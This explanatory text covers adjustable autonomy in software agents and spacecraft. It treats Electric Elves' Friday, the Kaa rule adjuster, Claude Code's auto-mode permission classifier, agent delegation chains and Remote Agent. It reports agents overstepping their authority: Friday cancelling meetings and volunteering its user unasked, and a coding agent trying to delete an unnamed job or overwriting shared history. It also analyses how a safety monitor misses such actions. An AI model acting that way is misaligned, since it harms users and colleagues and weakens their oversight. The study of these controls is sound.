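Scerri and colleagues ran into both problems in their own office. In Electric Elves, a project at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, each user had an agent named Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. Friday could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user for presentations, order lunch and post the user's location on a web page. It reached people through their workstations, phones and handheld computers, some of which had GPS.

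The first version of Friday learned when to ask the user. For each decision, Friday recorded about a dozen facts and asked the user what to do. A standard learning program turned these records into a decision tree, a branching series of tests that predicts the user's choice. Friday also asked whether the user wanted it to make such decisions alone in future, and the program used those replies to build a second tree that determined when Friday should hand a decision to the user.

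Early tests went well, but when the second tree told Friday to ask, it would wait indefinitely while the other people at the meeting wasted their time. The researchers then gave users five minutes to answer, after which Friday acted on its own. With this change, the agents ran around the clock and made some spectacular mistakes:

- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalized too far from its training examples.
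- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- One Friday delayed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying its rule correctly but took no account of the nuisance to everyone else.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he did not want to give, again after the time limit expired.

When the time limit expired, the decision passed to Friday, which had just correctly determined that it should not make the decision itself. Scerri and colleagues accept that Friday might in theory have learned to handle all these cases, but only with a very large amount of training data.

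*Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008) describes the lessons of the project, which began as research on coordination among software agents. It reports that the team did not anticipate several issues, including adjustable autonomy, privacy and social norms in the office.

### Planning a sequence of handovers

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single choice with a transfer-of-control strategy, a sequence of steps that the agent works out in advance. Each step is written as a letter. A means the agent decides, H means it gives the decision to the human, and D means it changes the plan with other people to delay the decision, for example by postponing a meeting. The agent goes through the steps in order and stops as soon as whoever has control makes the decision.

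In the strategy ADH, the agent first tries to decide. If it can't in time, perhaps because its computer is busy with more urgent work, it tells the others to expect a delay and then asks the person. Under H(5)A, the person has five minutes to answer before the decision passes to the agent. The learned Friday used this strategy every time it asked. The one-shot rules allow only A or H.

An agent that can take a decision back can risk giving it to someone who decides well but doesn't always answer. Because the agent plans the whole sequence of handoffs and delays, it can take into account that one long delay will annoy people less than 50 short ones.

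### The expected utility of a strategy

To compare strategies, Scerri and colleagues calculate how good the result of each is likely to be:

EU = ∫ P(t) × [EQ(t) − W(t)] dt

- EU is the expected utility of the strategy.
- P(t) is the probability density of an answer at time t from whoever has control.
- EQ(t) is the expected quality of that party's decision at time t, which takes into account both how likely a mistake is and how much it would cost.
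- W(t) is the wait cost, the total cost to the team of having no decision until time t. It stops rising at a deadline, after which further delay does no more damage.

The integral adds up the results for every possible time of answer, each weighted by its probability. If control changes hands, the calculation switches to the new party's P and EQ from that moment. A delay of length v, which the agent makes at time Δ at a cost of c, changes the wait cost for later times from W(t) to:

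W(Δ) + W(t − v) − W(Δ − v) + c

The team has already paid W(Δ), and from then on costs build up as if the clock had gone back by v.

Suppose a meeting is due to start at 3:00 and Maya isn't there. Friday has to tell the others whether she is coming. Her own decision would be worth 50 and Friday's guess 10. She has a 50 percent chance of answering after 5 minutes, a 25 percent chance of answering after 15, and a 25 percent chance of answering too late for the meeting. The wait cost is 0 at 3:00, 4 after 5 minutes, 30 after 15 and 200 from 3:30 onward. Postponing the meeting by 15 minutes reduces the value by 8. Since Maya can answer at only three times, a sum replaces the integral.

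Act now: 10 − 0 = 10

Ask and wait: 0.5 × (50 − 4) + 0.25 × (50 − 30) + 0.25 × (50 − 200) = −9.5

Ask, delay, then act: 0.5 × (50 − 4) + 0.25 × (50 − 4 − 8) + 0.25 × (10 − 4 − 8) = 32

In the last strategy, Friday asks Maya at 3:00 and, if she hasn't answered by 3:05, moves the meeting to 3:15. She can still answer during the delay, but if she hasn't by 3:15, Friday decides. The wait cost at 3:15 is only the 4 from the first five minutes, because the rescheduled meeting is only then due to begin.

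The table also includes a strategy without a delay and a case in which Maya is driving and has only a 5 percent chance of answering at each of the first two times.

| Strategy | Maya at her desk | Maya driving |
|---|---|---|
| Act now (A) | 10 | 10 |
| Ask and wait (H) | −9.5 | −131.7 |
| Ask, then act after 5 minutes (HA) | 26 | 8 |
| Ask, delay, then act (HDA) | 32 | 2.4 |

The strategy that works best when Maya is at her desk does worse than an immediate guess when she is on the road. The penalty for delaying also has to be small enough. If it were 20 instead of 8, asking with a delay would be no better than asking without one, even with Maya at her desk.

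Scerri and colleagues reach similar general conclusions, including that no strategy is best in all circumstances. An agent should eventually take a decision back if the expected harm from waiting longer outweighs the advantage of the person's judgment over its own. Delays help most when the chance of an answer is neither very low nor very high, because extra time doesn't help if the person won't answer or is about to answer anyway.

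For Electric Elves, they assumed average response times of five minutes at a workstation, an hour on a handheld computer and two days for an invitation to present. Asking and waiting indefinitely did badly in every case they calculated. For a small meeting with the user in the office, it scored −277, compared with 14.8 for acting at once and 41.9 for asking and then acting. With the user out of the department, it scored about −60 million. The last score is so extreme because they assumed that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, so it is better read as a reason to rule out the strategy than as an estimate of anyone's losses.

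They also ran the calculation on random teams of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers, and in 70 percent of cases the best strategy transferred control more than once. This suggests that the need for sequences was not limited to their office, although the simulations also assumed that costs rise exponentially.

### How Friday picks a strategy

If Maya leaves her desk after Friday has asked her, the best strategy changes, so Friday needs a way to choose its next step in any situation. Scerri and colleagues used a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of choices whose results depend partly on chance. It consists of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step.

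Friday's model had about 2,800 states for each meeting. Each state recorded who had control, whether the user had answered, where the user was, the status of the meeting and the time relative to its start. Friday could ask, wait, postpone or cancel the meeting, or announce that the user would or wouldn't attend. It was rewarded for a successful meeting with the user present, and penalized for keeping people waiting, rescheduling and contacting the user.

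The value V of each state s is the best total reward that Friday can expect from there:

V(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)]

Here R(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that it leads to state s′. The sum covers every possible next state. A computer starts with rough values, keeps recalculating them until they settle, and then records the best action for each state. Computer scientists call this table a policy, which differs from the KAoS use of the word to mean an enforced rule.

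Friday never has to write out a whole strategy, because the value of each action includes what can happen afterwards. In one situation, Friday follows its table by asking the user, waiting when no answer comes, and then postponing the meeting by 15 minutes, which amounts to the strategy HD. The model also gives a fourth delay an infinite penalty, so Friday can't keep postponing the same meeting.

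About ten people used this version heavily from June to December 2000, and their agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were moved or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of these changes by itself. It repeated none of the four kinds of mistake. This is good evidence that the method worked in a real office, but nobody ran the two versions side by side, and the users included the researchers who had built the system and designed the new version with those mistakes in mind.

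The agents also changed how people behaved. Some users began arriving a minute or two early so that Friday wouldn't decide they were late and postpone the meeting. Others felt they had less privacy with their location on the web.

A complicated model was not always necessary. Friday also ran auctions to choose the presenter for research meetings, under conditions that varied little. When the researchers replaced the decision process with three lines of code for the strategy HA and replayed three past auctions, the code closed them within a few hours of the times the full model had chosen.

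Two simplifications limit how well the results apply to other settings. Friday's model assumes that any answer from the user is correct, so asking has no drawback except the time and trouble. It also treats each decision separately, although a person who receives ten questions at once will take longer to answer them. Scerri, Sycara and Tambe (2004), in *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination*, applied transfer-of-control strategies to a small number of people working with many drones, where such queues matter more, but reported only initial results.

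### Why agents ask most in the middle range

Scerri and colleagues also varied the cost of rescheduling in Friday's model and counted the states in which its best action was to ask. The count was highest at medium costs, a pattern they said nobody had reported before.

If rescheduling a meeting would cause little disruption, Friday can postpone it without asking, since a mistake does little damage. If rescheduling would be very disruptive, Friday can be confident that it should not postpone, so it doesn't need to ask. Friday is unsure enough for the user's opinion to be worth the interruption only when the disruption would be moderate.

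The same pattern appeared when the cost of keeping colleagues waiting changed, but for a different reason at the high end. When that cost is very high, Friday decides for itself because it can't risk a slow answer, even though its decision may be poor. An agent that maximizes the team's expected utility can therefore take a decision away from its user when the stakes are high. This finding comes from the best actions in one office model, not from observing people, so the peak may lie elsewhere, or not exist, in other systems. Still, a designer can't assume that higher costs will make an agent ask more.

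### Safety constraints

Some users wanted to be sure that Friday would ask them in particular situations, so Scerri and colleagues let them set constraints that forbid or require particular states or actions. Some users forbade any state with a meeting at noon, which stopped Friday from moving meetings into their lunch hour. Others forbade Friday to act by itself in certain situations. For example, a user who knows that she always answers in her office could specify that, when she is there at the time of a meeting, Friday may take no action except asking her.

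If every action in a state is forbidden, the state itself becomes forbidden, and so does any action that might lead to it. Friday first avoids violating prohibitions, then satisfies as many requirements as it can, and only then maximizes expected utility. Scerri and colleagues prove that an agent following this procedure will never break a prohibition if it starts in a state from which it can avoid doing so.

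The proof covers only Friday's model of the world. If that model places the user in her office when she has gone out, Friday will apply the office rule in the wrong situation. Friday also applies the constraints in its own planning, whereas a KAoS guard checks an agent's actions from outside. A user who forces Friday to ask her regains her authority, but the problem of what happens if she doesn't answer returns.

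Users wrote ten distinct constraints, which ruled out 1,180 of the 2,760 states in one version of the model and cut the time to calculate the best actions by 28 percent. No single user was willing or able to write all ten, so Friday still needed its decision process for the cases a user's constraints didn't cover.

### Whether language-model agents ask at the right moments

Friday chose from a short list of actions, and its designers knew which facts it might lack. Language-model agents, by contrast, work from ordinary written requests, which often leave something out without anyone noticing. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests of how well AI assistants support their users' control, connects this problem to Horvitz's 1999 complaint about software agents' "poor guessing about the goals and needs of users". It gives models credit for asking a question when a request lacks crucial information,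 but deducts 4 of 10 points if the question misses the most important gap.

How often agents ask the user questions varies widely. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models in 100 sessions each, on incompletely specified office tasks, with a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in 23 percent, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43 percent of the way through the task, and Claude halfway through. Because the conditions were the same, the differences must come largely from the models. A question halfway through may come too late to save work already done on a wrong assumption.

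Newer models still ask many of the wrong questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, who leave some of their requirements unsaid. On information-finding tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23 percent of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8 percent, and no other model did so in more than 5 percent. Of the 609 questions the models asked in all, 24 percent were about something the user had left out, 53 percent were about something the user had already stated, and the rest were unrelated to any requirement.

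Asking did not reliably improve the outcome either. On the same task, four models did better when they asked a question and five did worse. This is partly because 9 percent of the simulated user's answers contradicted the task. Agents that received such an answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others. Real users contradict themselves too, so it would be unsafe here to assume, as Friday does, that every answer is correct.

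An agent can get the right result by guessing when it should have asked. *EgoUseBench* (2026) has agents pick items on websites using first-person images and a request that may fit several items. It also examines what each agent knew when it made its choice in the successful runs. In 20 of 23 successes by a model listed as Terra, and 18 of 21 by Gemini, there were still at least two plausible items that called for different choices. Each model received an answer that resolved the ambiguity in only one run. A test that checks only the final choice would count these guesses as successes, so training agents on such a test would reward guessing.

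Developers can instead reward a model for asking good questions. *SpeakRL* (2025) trained a model on when and what to ask, using another language model to grade its questions. Training raised the model's success rate by 80 percent, to about 5 percent above that of Claude Sonnet 4. But the training conversations and their ambiguities were synthetic, and real users may be vague in other ways.

This research deals mainly with the first half of Friday's problem, which is whether to ask the user and what to ask. The simulated users in *PersonaCUABench* are programs that reply to questions, so the results don't cover a user who has gone home for the night. An agent that works overnight also needs an estimate of when its user will answer, a way to postpone the decision without much harm, and a rule for when to stop waiting.

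## When a machine sets another machine's limits

A guard that blocks an agent's request can refer the agent to a person, but that person may be asleep, busy or out of radio contact. The developers of KAoS built Kaa, short for "KAoS adjustable autonomy", for these situations. This component can change another agent's permissions and duties while work is under way, without involving a person. Jung and colleagues announced the plan in 2004, and the conference paper *Kaa* (2005) presented a working version.

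Jung and colleagues wanted adjustments to balance convenience (handing all the work to the machine) against comfort (keeping back whatever the machine can't be trusted to do well). Operators had always struck that balance themselves when they changed a rule, but with Kaa, a program does it for them.

### How Kaa decides

Kaa steps in when the current arrangement has failed or probably will, and no competent person with the authority to change it is available. It then compares the possible adjustments with each other and with making no change.

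Kaa makes the comparison with an influence diagram, a chart that links the available choices, the uncertain facts and the value of each outcome. From the diagram, it calculates the expected utility of each choice, the same kind of average that Friday, the office assistant in Electric Elves, used to decide when to ask its user. Kaa keeps the present arrangement if no change scores higher.

Suppose a robot has a duty to sound a beeper before it moves, so that people nearby can get out of its way. If the beeper fails and the duty stays in force, the robot has to stand still until somebody repairs the beeper. Kaa can suspend the duty so that the robot can carry on with its job.

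Here is the comparison with invented numbers. Finishing the job is worth 100, and standing still to wait for the repair is worth 40, because the robot will finish late. Hitting somebody subtracts 1,000. Without the beeper, the chance of a collision is 2 percent in a quiet corridor and 10 percent in a busy one.

Keep the duty: 40

Suspend it in the quiet corridor: 100 − 0.02 × 1,000 = 80

Suspend it in the busy corridor: 100 − 0.10 × 1,000 = 0

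Kaa would suspend the duty in the quiet corridor and keep it in the busy one. The two choices are equally good when the chance of a collision is 6 percent. A third choice, replacing the duty with a duty to flash the robot's lights, might be better than both. It would be worth 70 in the busy corridor if flashing the lights reduced the risk there to 3 percent. Kaa can choose it only if somebody has included it in the diagram.

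The value placed on a collision matters even more. If the designers had set it at 5,000, suspending the duty in the quiet corridor would be worth 0, and the robot would stay where it was. Whoever enters the values therefore determines many of Kaa's decisions in advance, possibly without having considered beepers.

### The uncertain mine

Kaa's developers demonstrated it in naval mine-clearing research funded by the US Office of Naval Research. In the hard case, a robot finds an object that may be a mine. The rules reserve the decision for a human operator, but the operator doesn't answer the robot's request in time. Kaa may then let the robot mark the object as a mine without the operator's approval.

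Suspending the duty to beep was easier to justify because the robot could no longer beep. In the mine case nothing has broken, and the operator is slow but still able to decide. Kaa is therefore setting aside a rule whose whole purpose was to keep a person in charge.

In another invented example, there is a 30 percent chance that the object is a mine. The penalty is 20 for clearing a harmless object, 1,000 for missing a real mine, and 5 for each minute of waiting. The operator is always right once reached.

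| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Mark the object as a mine now | 0.7 × 20 = 14 |
| Leave it unmarked and move on | 0.3 × 1,000 = 300 |
| Wait, if the operator answers after 2 minutes | 2 × 5 = 10 |
| Wait, if the operator answers after 10 minutes | 10 × 5 = 50 |

Waiting for the operator is better only if the answer comes within 2.8 minutes. After that, by this calculation, it is better to let the robot go ahead, even though the operator has better judgment.

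The example also depends on which kind of mistake the robot can make. A false mark wastes a clearance team's time, and somebody can remove it later, but wrongly declaring an object harmless could sink a ship. A careful administrator would therefore let Kaa give the robot permission to mark uncertain objects, but never to declare them harmless.

The 30 percent figure most likely comes from the robot's own sensors and software. If so, a robot that misjudges an object passes its mistake on to Kaa, and having a separate program make the decision adds less protection than it seems to. The demonstration showed that such an adjuster can run on a realistic task, but not how often Kaa's exceptions would be right at sea.

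### Who decides first

When both a person and Kaa could grant an exception, an administrator can choose one of four ways to order them for each rule.

- Person only: the agent waits for as long as it takes. This suits exceptions that could do lasting harm.
- Kaa only: nobody is interrupted, which suits frequent and minor exceptions.
- Person first, then Kaa: the person has a limited time to answer, as in the mine case.
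- Kaa first, then the person: Kaa settles the clear cases and refers the rest.

The third order resembles Friday asking and then acting, except that Friday took the decision back itself, whereas the robot receives it from another program. Choosing rule by rule means the same robot could need a person's consent to enter an area with divers but only Kaa's consent to move without beeping.

### What binds the adjuster

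If Kaa can change the rules, something has to limit Kaa. Its designers put it under KAoS policy, like any other agent. A second program could limit Kaa instead, but it would need limits too, and so would a third.

The KAoS vocabulary lists "policy actions", which are operations on the rules themselves, alongside ordinary actions such as moving or sending a message. Jung and colleagues note that KAoS can therefore reason about changes to its rules without a special mechanism for rules about rules. An administrator might write rules that let Kaa suspend the duty to beep but forbid it to lift the ban on entering an area with divers or to change any rule about itself. The last restriction prevents Kaa from giving itself a new permission and then using it.

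An adjuster's rules could still override such limits, depending on the order of precedence. Its rules are usually the newest, so where newer rules outrank older ones, the administrator's limits would be safe only if they had higher priority numbers than Kaa could assign.

The chain of adjusters therefore ends with a person, but one who made the decision earlier and may not have foreseen the situation. The designers also acknowledge two drawbacks. People lose some ability to predict what the robot will do, so a colleague who has learned that it always beeps may step in front of it when it doesn't. Kaa can also lack the knowledge, ability or permission to make a good adjustment, just as the robot can.

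### Claude Code's auto mode

Kaa needs a numerical value for each outcome, and few people could supply these values for everything a general-purpose agent might do. A language model can instead judge a request from its wording. In 2026 Anthropic began using one this way in Claude Code, an agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer.

By default, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93 percent of these requests and pay less attention to them over time. Some switch the requests off altogether. Auto mode leaves the decision to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks actions. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described it. It decides whether a single action falls within what the user has already authorized, whereas Kaa changes the rules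 that apply to an agent.

Requests go through three tiers.

1. Claude Code allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, and actions that the user has specifically permitted. Auto mode drops very broad permissions, such as one to run any command, because the classifier would otherwise never see the most dangerous requests.
2. It allows changes to files inside the project folder, since programmers keep a history of versions there and can review what the agent did.
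3. The classifier judges everything else, including commands, web requests and the creation of other agents.

In the third tier, the classifier first checks the action against more than 20 blocking rules, which cover actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, rely on untrusted sources, or bypass review and affect other people's work. It then looks for exceptions and finally considers what the user asked for. Users can edit the rules and exceptions, and can list the outside services they trust. One standard rule stops the agent from changing its own permission settings, which is also how Kaa's designers answered the regress.

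Under Anthropic's instructions for reading the user's intent, anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. In one incident at the company, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent looked through a list of running jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to a colleague. The classifier is meant to block this because the user never named that job.

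The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they can't lead it to accept a harmful action. It also doesn't receive the files and web pages the agent has read, so instructions hidden in them can't reach it directly, but it can't tell whether the agent found a job number in a list or made it up. When Anthropic added the explanations and the material the agent had read, the classifier became worse at catching unauthorized actions. When it received only the agent's actions, it caught the most unauthorized actions but also blocked things that users had plainly requested.

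### How often the classifier is wrong

The classifier works in two stages. A quick check, instructed to block when in doubt, screens every action that reaches the third tier. A slower check, which reasons step by step, then reviews only the actions the first one flagged.

| Test set | Error | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
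| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Action let through | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Action let through | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check can clear an action but can't block one that the quick check passed, so it cuts needless interruptions by a factor of about 20 and also lets more harmful actions through. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff because people who are interrupted too often go back to switching the checks off.

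The 17 percent is about nine actions out of 52. With a sample this small, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 9 to 30 percent. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused at the time or that somebody flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. Anthropic was also testing its own product on its own staff's work.

In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent overwrites the shared record of earlier versions. The classifier treats the request as permission, although the user never mentioned overwriting anything. Anthropic reworded the classifier's instructions to correct this, but every version it tried did more harm than good.

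Anthropic considers 17 percent a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise run the agent without any checks, but arguably a step backward for people who review every request carefully. It advises against replacing careful review with auto mode on high-stakes systems. Because a Claude model is judging a Claude agent, the two may share some misunderstandings, and hiding the agent's explanations would not remove them.

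When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. KAoS had a similar service, which told an agent how to make a forbidden action comply with policy. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops and turns to the user. If it is running without a user at the screen, it shuts down instead.

Here the program decides first and the person second, but the person hears only about repeated refusals. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of harmless actions, an agent that did nothing wrong would take about 5,000 actions on average to collect 20 mistaken blocks, so honest work should seldom reach the limit. But nobody hears about harmful actions that the classifier allows.

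### Agents that delegate to agents

Claude Code can also give part of a job to a second agent. To a classifier monitoring the second agent, the first agent's instructions look like the user's own words, so anything in them seems authorized. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the task before the first agent hands it over, and this check can stop the handover. The classifier also reviews everything the second agent did before its results go back, but this review can only attach a warning to the results.

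Chains can be much longer than this. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, proposes a framework for networks in which agents from different companies hire each other. The paper reports no tests of the framework.

Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on organizations, where it means the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. Today's agents have a wide zone, because they generally comply with any request that doesn't trigger a safety filter. In a chain, each agent can then act as an "unthinking router" that passes on a slightly wrong instruction. If each handover had an independent 95 percent chance (an invented figure) of preserving what the user meant, five handovers would preserve it only 77 percent of the time. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to notice when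 a request is technically acceptable but ambiguous in its context, and then question it or ask a person.

The first agent in a delegation chain often can't observe the last one. If agent A delegates work to B, and B delegates it to C, A may have no contract with C, and B may have reason not to reveal who C is. Tomašev and colleagues propose that B check C's work and send A a signed report on it. A then judges how well B checks, ideally with a certificate from an outside body. B is also responsible to A for whatever C does, as a builder is responsible to a homeowner for the work of an electrician the builder hires.

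Under the usual principle, each agent passes on only part of its own authority. Tomašev and colleagues add "meta-permissions", which govern the permissions that an agent may grant to others. An agent may be good at a task but a poor judge of who else can do it, in which case an outside party would have to approve the transfer. They also propose automatic cut-offs, which would cancel an agent's permissions along the whole chain if its reputation dropped suddenly or it began to behave suspiciously. The cut-off would therefore also adjust agents' autonomy, and a false alarm could stop a great deal of legitimate work at once.

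### Why reversibility and verifiability should set the limits

Tomašev and colleagues list 11 characteristics of a task, including cost, duration and complexity. The two that matter most in deciding how much freedom an agent should have are reversibility, which is how far somebody can undo the effects, and verifiability, which is how easily somebody can check the result.

An agent's ability indicates how often it will make mistakes. What happens after a mistake depends on whether people can notice it and whether they can undo it. Both are necessary, because people won't undo an error they haven't noticed, and they may notice that a database is gone but have no way to restore it.

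| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Changing code that has automated tests: the agent can work alone | Drafting a research summary: the agent can work alone, but an expert should read the draft before anyone relies on it |
| Hard to undo | Paying an invoice: a person or program compares it with the order before the money leaves | Choosing equipment for an oil well: a person decides, with the agent's advice |

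The last job led ExxonMobil to restrict its field-report system to giving advice. The mine-clearing robot belongs in the second column because an uncertain object is by definition hard to check, but it belongs in the upper row because somebody can later remove its mark. Claude Code's second tier is based on the same reasoning, since changes to files with a version history can be undone.

In the framework, if a reversible part of the job fails, the delegating agent can give it to another agent automatically. If an irreversible and critical part fails, the agent has to stop or call a person. Agents can hold standing permissions for routine, reversible work, but in areas such as health care they would receive access only for the task at hand, sometimes with a person's approval.

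Verifiability sets limits earlier, when an agent divides up the work. Under what Tomašev and colleagues call "contract-first decomposition", an agent may delegate a task only if somebody can check the result precisely. Otherwise, it has to split the task until each part can be checked that way. This works well for software, where each part can have a test, but it is doubtful for open-ended research or design, because every part may pass its check and the whole may still be poor.

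Checking also costs money. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents that compete on price to skip it, and worry that poorer users will end up with unchecked work. They want checks to be compulsory for some tasks, such as those involving payments or health data. But for short, predictable and unimportant tasks, they accept that the whole system would cost more than the work is worth.

Neither property is always clear in advance. A programmer can restore an old version of a file, but not if a colleague has built on the new one and shipped it to customers. So an agent, or the program that sets its limits, can be wrong about whether an action is reversible, and the error will tend to surface only when somebody tries to undo the action.

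For long chains of delegation, Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full responsibility for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the user for fresh authority. The first option works only if the agent, or a company behind it, can pay for the damage. The second brings a person back into the decision, but it requires that the person can be reached and that stopping halfway does no harm. Stopping can do harm if, for example, the agent has moved only half of a company's customer records to a new system.

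## Spacecraft that plan for themselves between contacts with Earth

An agent that stops to ask for new authority needs someone who can answer in time, and people on Earth can't do that for a distant spacecraft. Even at the speed of light, a radio signal from Earth takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the two planets are in their orbits, and about four hours to reach Neptune. If a spacecraft at Neptune sends a question to its ground team on Earth, the reply arrives more than eight hours later even if the team answers at once.

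### How long a spacecraft is on its own

Spacecraft near Earth are also out of contact most of the time. A typical one in low Earth orbit has eight chances a day to communicate, each about ten minutes long, according to Sherwood, Chien and colleagues (2005) in *Operational Lessons Learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment*. That leaves it out of contact for about 94 percent of the day. Some deep-space missions make contact only once a week or once every several weeks.

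This matters more when the spacecraft can't wait. Castano, Vaquero and colleagues (2021), in *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, point out that a lander in trouble typically stops what it is doing, which gives the ground team time to respond, but a spacecraft flying past a planet can't stop. Suppose a probe passes Neptune's moon Triton at 10 kilometers a second and photographs an unexpected eruption. By the time an instruction to look again arrives, the probe is about 300,000 kilometers away.

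Sending another probe takes years. Ono, Selva and colleagues (2026) note in *Planetary Exploration 3.0* that launch opportunities to Mars come every 26 months and the trip takes six to eight months, while the trip to Saturn's moons takes about ten years.

A long communication delay doesn't require much independence if the ground team can predict what the spacecraft will meet. Voyager 2 flew past Neptune in 1989 on commands engineers had prepared in advance. Its pictures revealed geysers on Triton, but the spacecraft could not detect them itself and change its plan.

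### Timed commands and goals

Ground teams traditionally send a spacecraft a long list of timed commands. The European standard on spacecraft operability, ECSS-E-ST-70-11C, distinguishes four levels of autonomy at which a spacecraft can carry out its mission. In the table's example, a spacecraft has to photograph three asteroids, and its turn toward the first takes 20 minutes longer than expected.

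| Level | How the spacecraft works | What happens to the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | People on Earth control it directly, and on-board software handles only safety | Operators postpone the first picture, if they notice in time |
| E2 | It stores commands and carries them out at set times | The camera takes the first picture on schedule, while pointing the wrong way |
| E3 | On-board procedures respond to events | The camera waits for the turn to end, but the other pictures may no longer fit |
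| E4 | It receives goals, and plans and replans how to meet them | The planner reschedules the pictures and drops the least important if necessary |

In Miller's terms, a ground team delegates a plan at E2 and a goal at E4. The standard grades fault handling separately, so a spacecraft may recover well from failures and still follow a fixed timetable. A spacecraft that can work at E4 can usually also accept timed commands, so the ground team can lower its autonomy during the mission.

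### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

Engineers at NASA's Ames Research Center and its Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) designed the Remote Agent software with adjustable autonomy. It could run a conventional sequence of commands, carry out a plan made on Earth, or make its own plan from goals. In May 1999 it took control of the engine, camera, navigation and pointing of Deep Space 1, a NASA probe launched to test 12 new technologies. For the flight, Bernard, Dorais and colleagues reduced the stored goals to two: spending an hour a day on navigation and running the ion engine for at most 12 hours (*Remote Agent Experiment*, 2000).

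Three programs turned these goals into action.

- The planner worked out a schedule. Navigation required pictures of asteroids, so the planner obtained a list of suitable asteroids from the navigation software, scheduled the pictures and added any turns needed to point the camera. Making a plan took 50 to 90 minutes on about a quarter of the spacecraft's processor.
- The executive broke each task into commands, sent them and checked the results. If a device that should have been on went off, the executive turned it on again.
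- The fault diagnosis program, Livingstone, compared the commands and sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft. It looked for a combination of working and broken parts that would explain the readings, then suggested a repair.

If the repair failed, the executive requested a new plan that would still meet the goals. If the problem was too serious for that, the software waited for help from Earth, as JPL's *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command* explains. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that a single command from the ground, or from the spacecraft's ordinary fault protection, would disable Remote Agent completely. This kind of control helped persuade the Deep Space 1 managers to allow the test.

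The test began on Monday, May 17. The team simulated a camera switch that was stuck on, and the planner responded with a new plan that left the camera running. But at about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team realized that Remote Agent had not turned off the ion engine when it should have. Two processes in the executive were each waiting for a signal from the other, so the plan could not continue. The 12-hour limit was part of the plan, and the program that should have applied it had stalled.

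Neither the spacecraft nor the rest of Remote Agent was in danger. The team used low-level commands to find out more, then ended the test with about 70 percent of its objectives met. By late afternoon the engineers had found the cause, and they soon wrote a fix. Overnight, they took about ten hours to design and test a six-hour experiment to cover the remaining objectives.

The managers approved the new experiment but refused to send the correction because nobody had tested it enough. They were more willing to give tested software new goals than to change its code. They judged that the fault was very unlikely to recur within six hours, and the team prepared a procedure in case it did. On Friday a message about the engine never reached Remote Agent, so the software's estimate of the engine's state was wrong. The error turned out to be harmless, and the software completed the remaining objectives.

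*AI for Science in Space* (2026) describes Remote Agent's flight as a restricted experiment that demonstrated important capabilities and exposed a problem that needed attention from the ground. That is fair, because the software was in control for only two periods, of 29 hours and six hours, and the hardware faults it handled were simulated.

### What Earth Observing-1 chose for itself

The Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment lasted much longer, on the Earth-orbiting satellite Earth Observing-1. The satellite could take more pictures than it could send down, so JPL's software analyzed them on board. The software sorted the pixels into land, water, ice, snow, cloud and fresh lava, then compared the result with an earlier picture of the same place.

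In a typical case, the satellite photographs Mount Etna. If the software detects fresh lava, the satellite sends the picture to Earth, and the software can schedule another look. If the software detects nothing new, it can discard the picture and add the next target on the scientists' list to the plan. An on-board planner then rearranges the work around the available power, storage and viewing times, which takes tens of minutes on the satellite's slow processor. A separate program checks each command before it goes to the spacecraft.

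The engineers increased the satellite's autonomy in stages. In 2003 they tested the cloud detector alone, then had the satellite carry out plans that the planner had made on Earth. In early 2004 they began sending it goals, and in April it first changed its plan in response to its own pictures. *Enhancing Science and Automating Operations using Onboard Autonomy* (Sherwood, Chien and colleagues, 2006) compares the work before and after the increase in autonomy.

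| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking the scientific targets | People | People |
| Choosing targets that fit the schedule | People | Planner on Earth |
| Scheduling transmissions and turns | People | Planner on Earth |
| Changing priorities after a picture | People | Software on board |
| Rescheduling | People, sometimes over several days | Planner on board, in minutes |
| Working out maneuvers to maintain the orbit | People | People |

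So the satellite chose among targets that scientists had ranked, and people kept the maneuvers that could endanger the mission.

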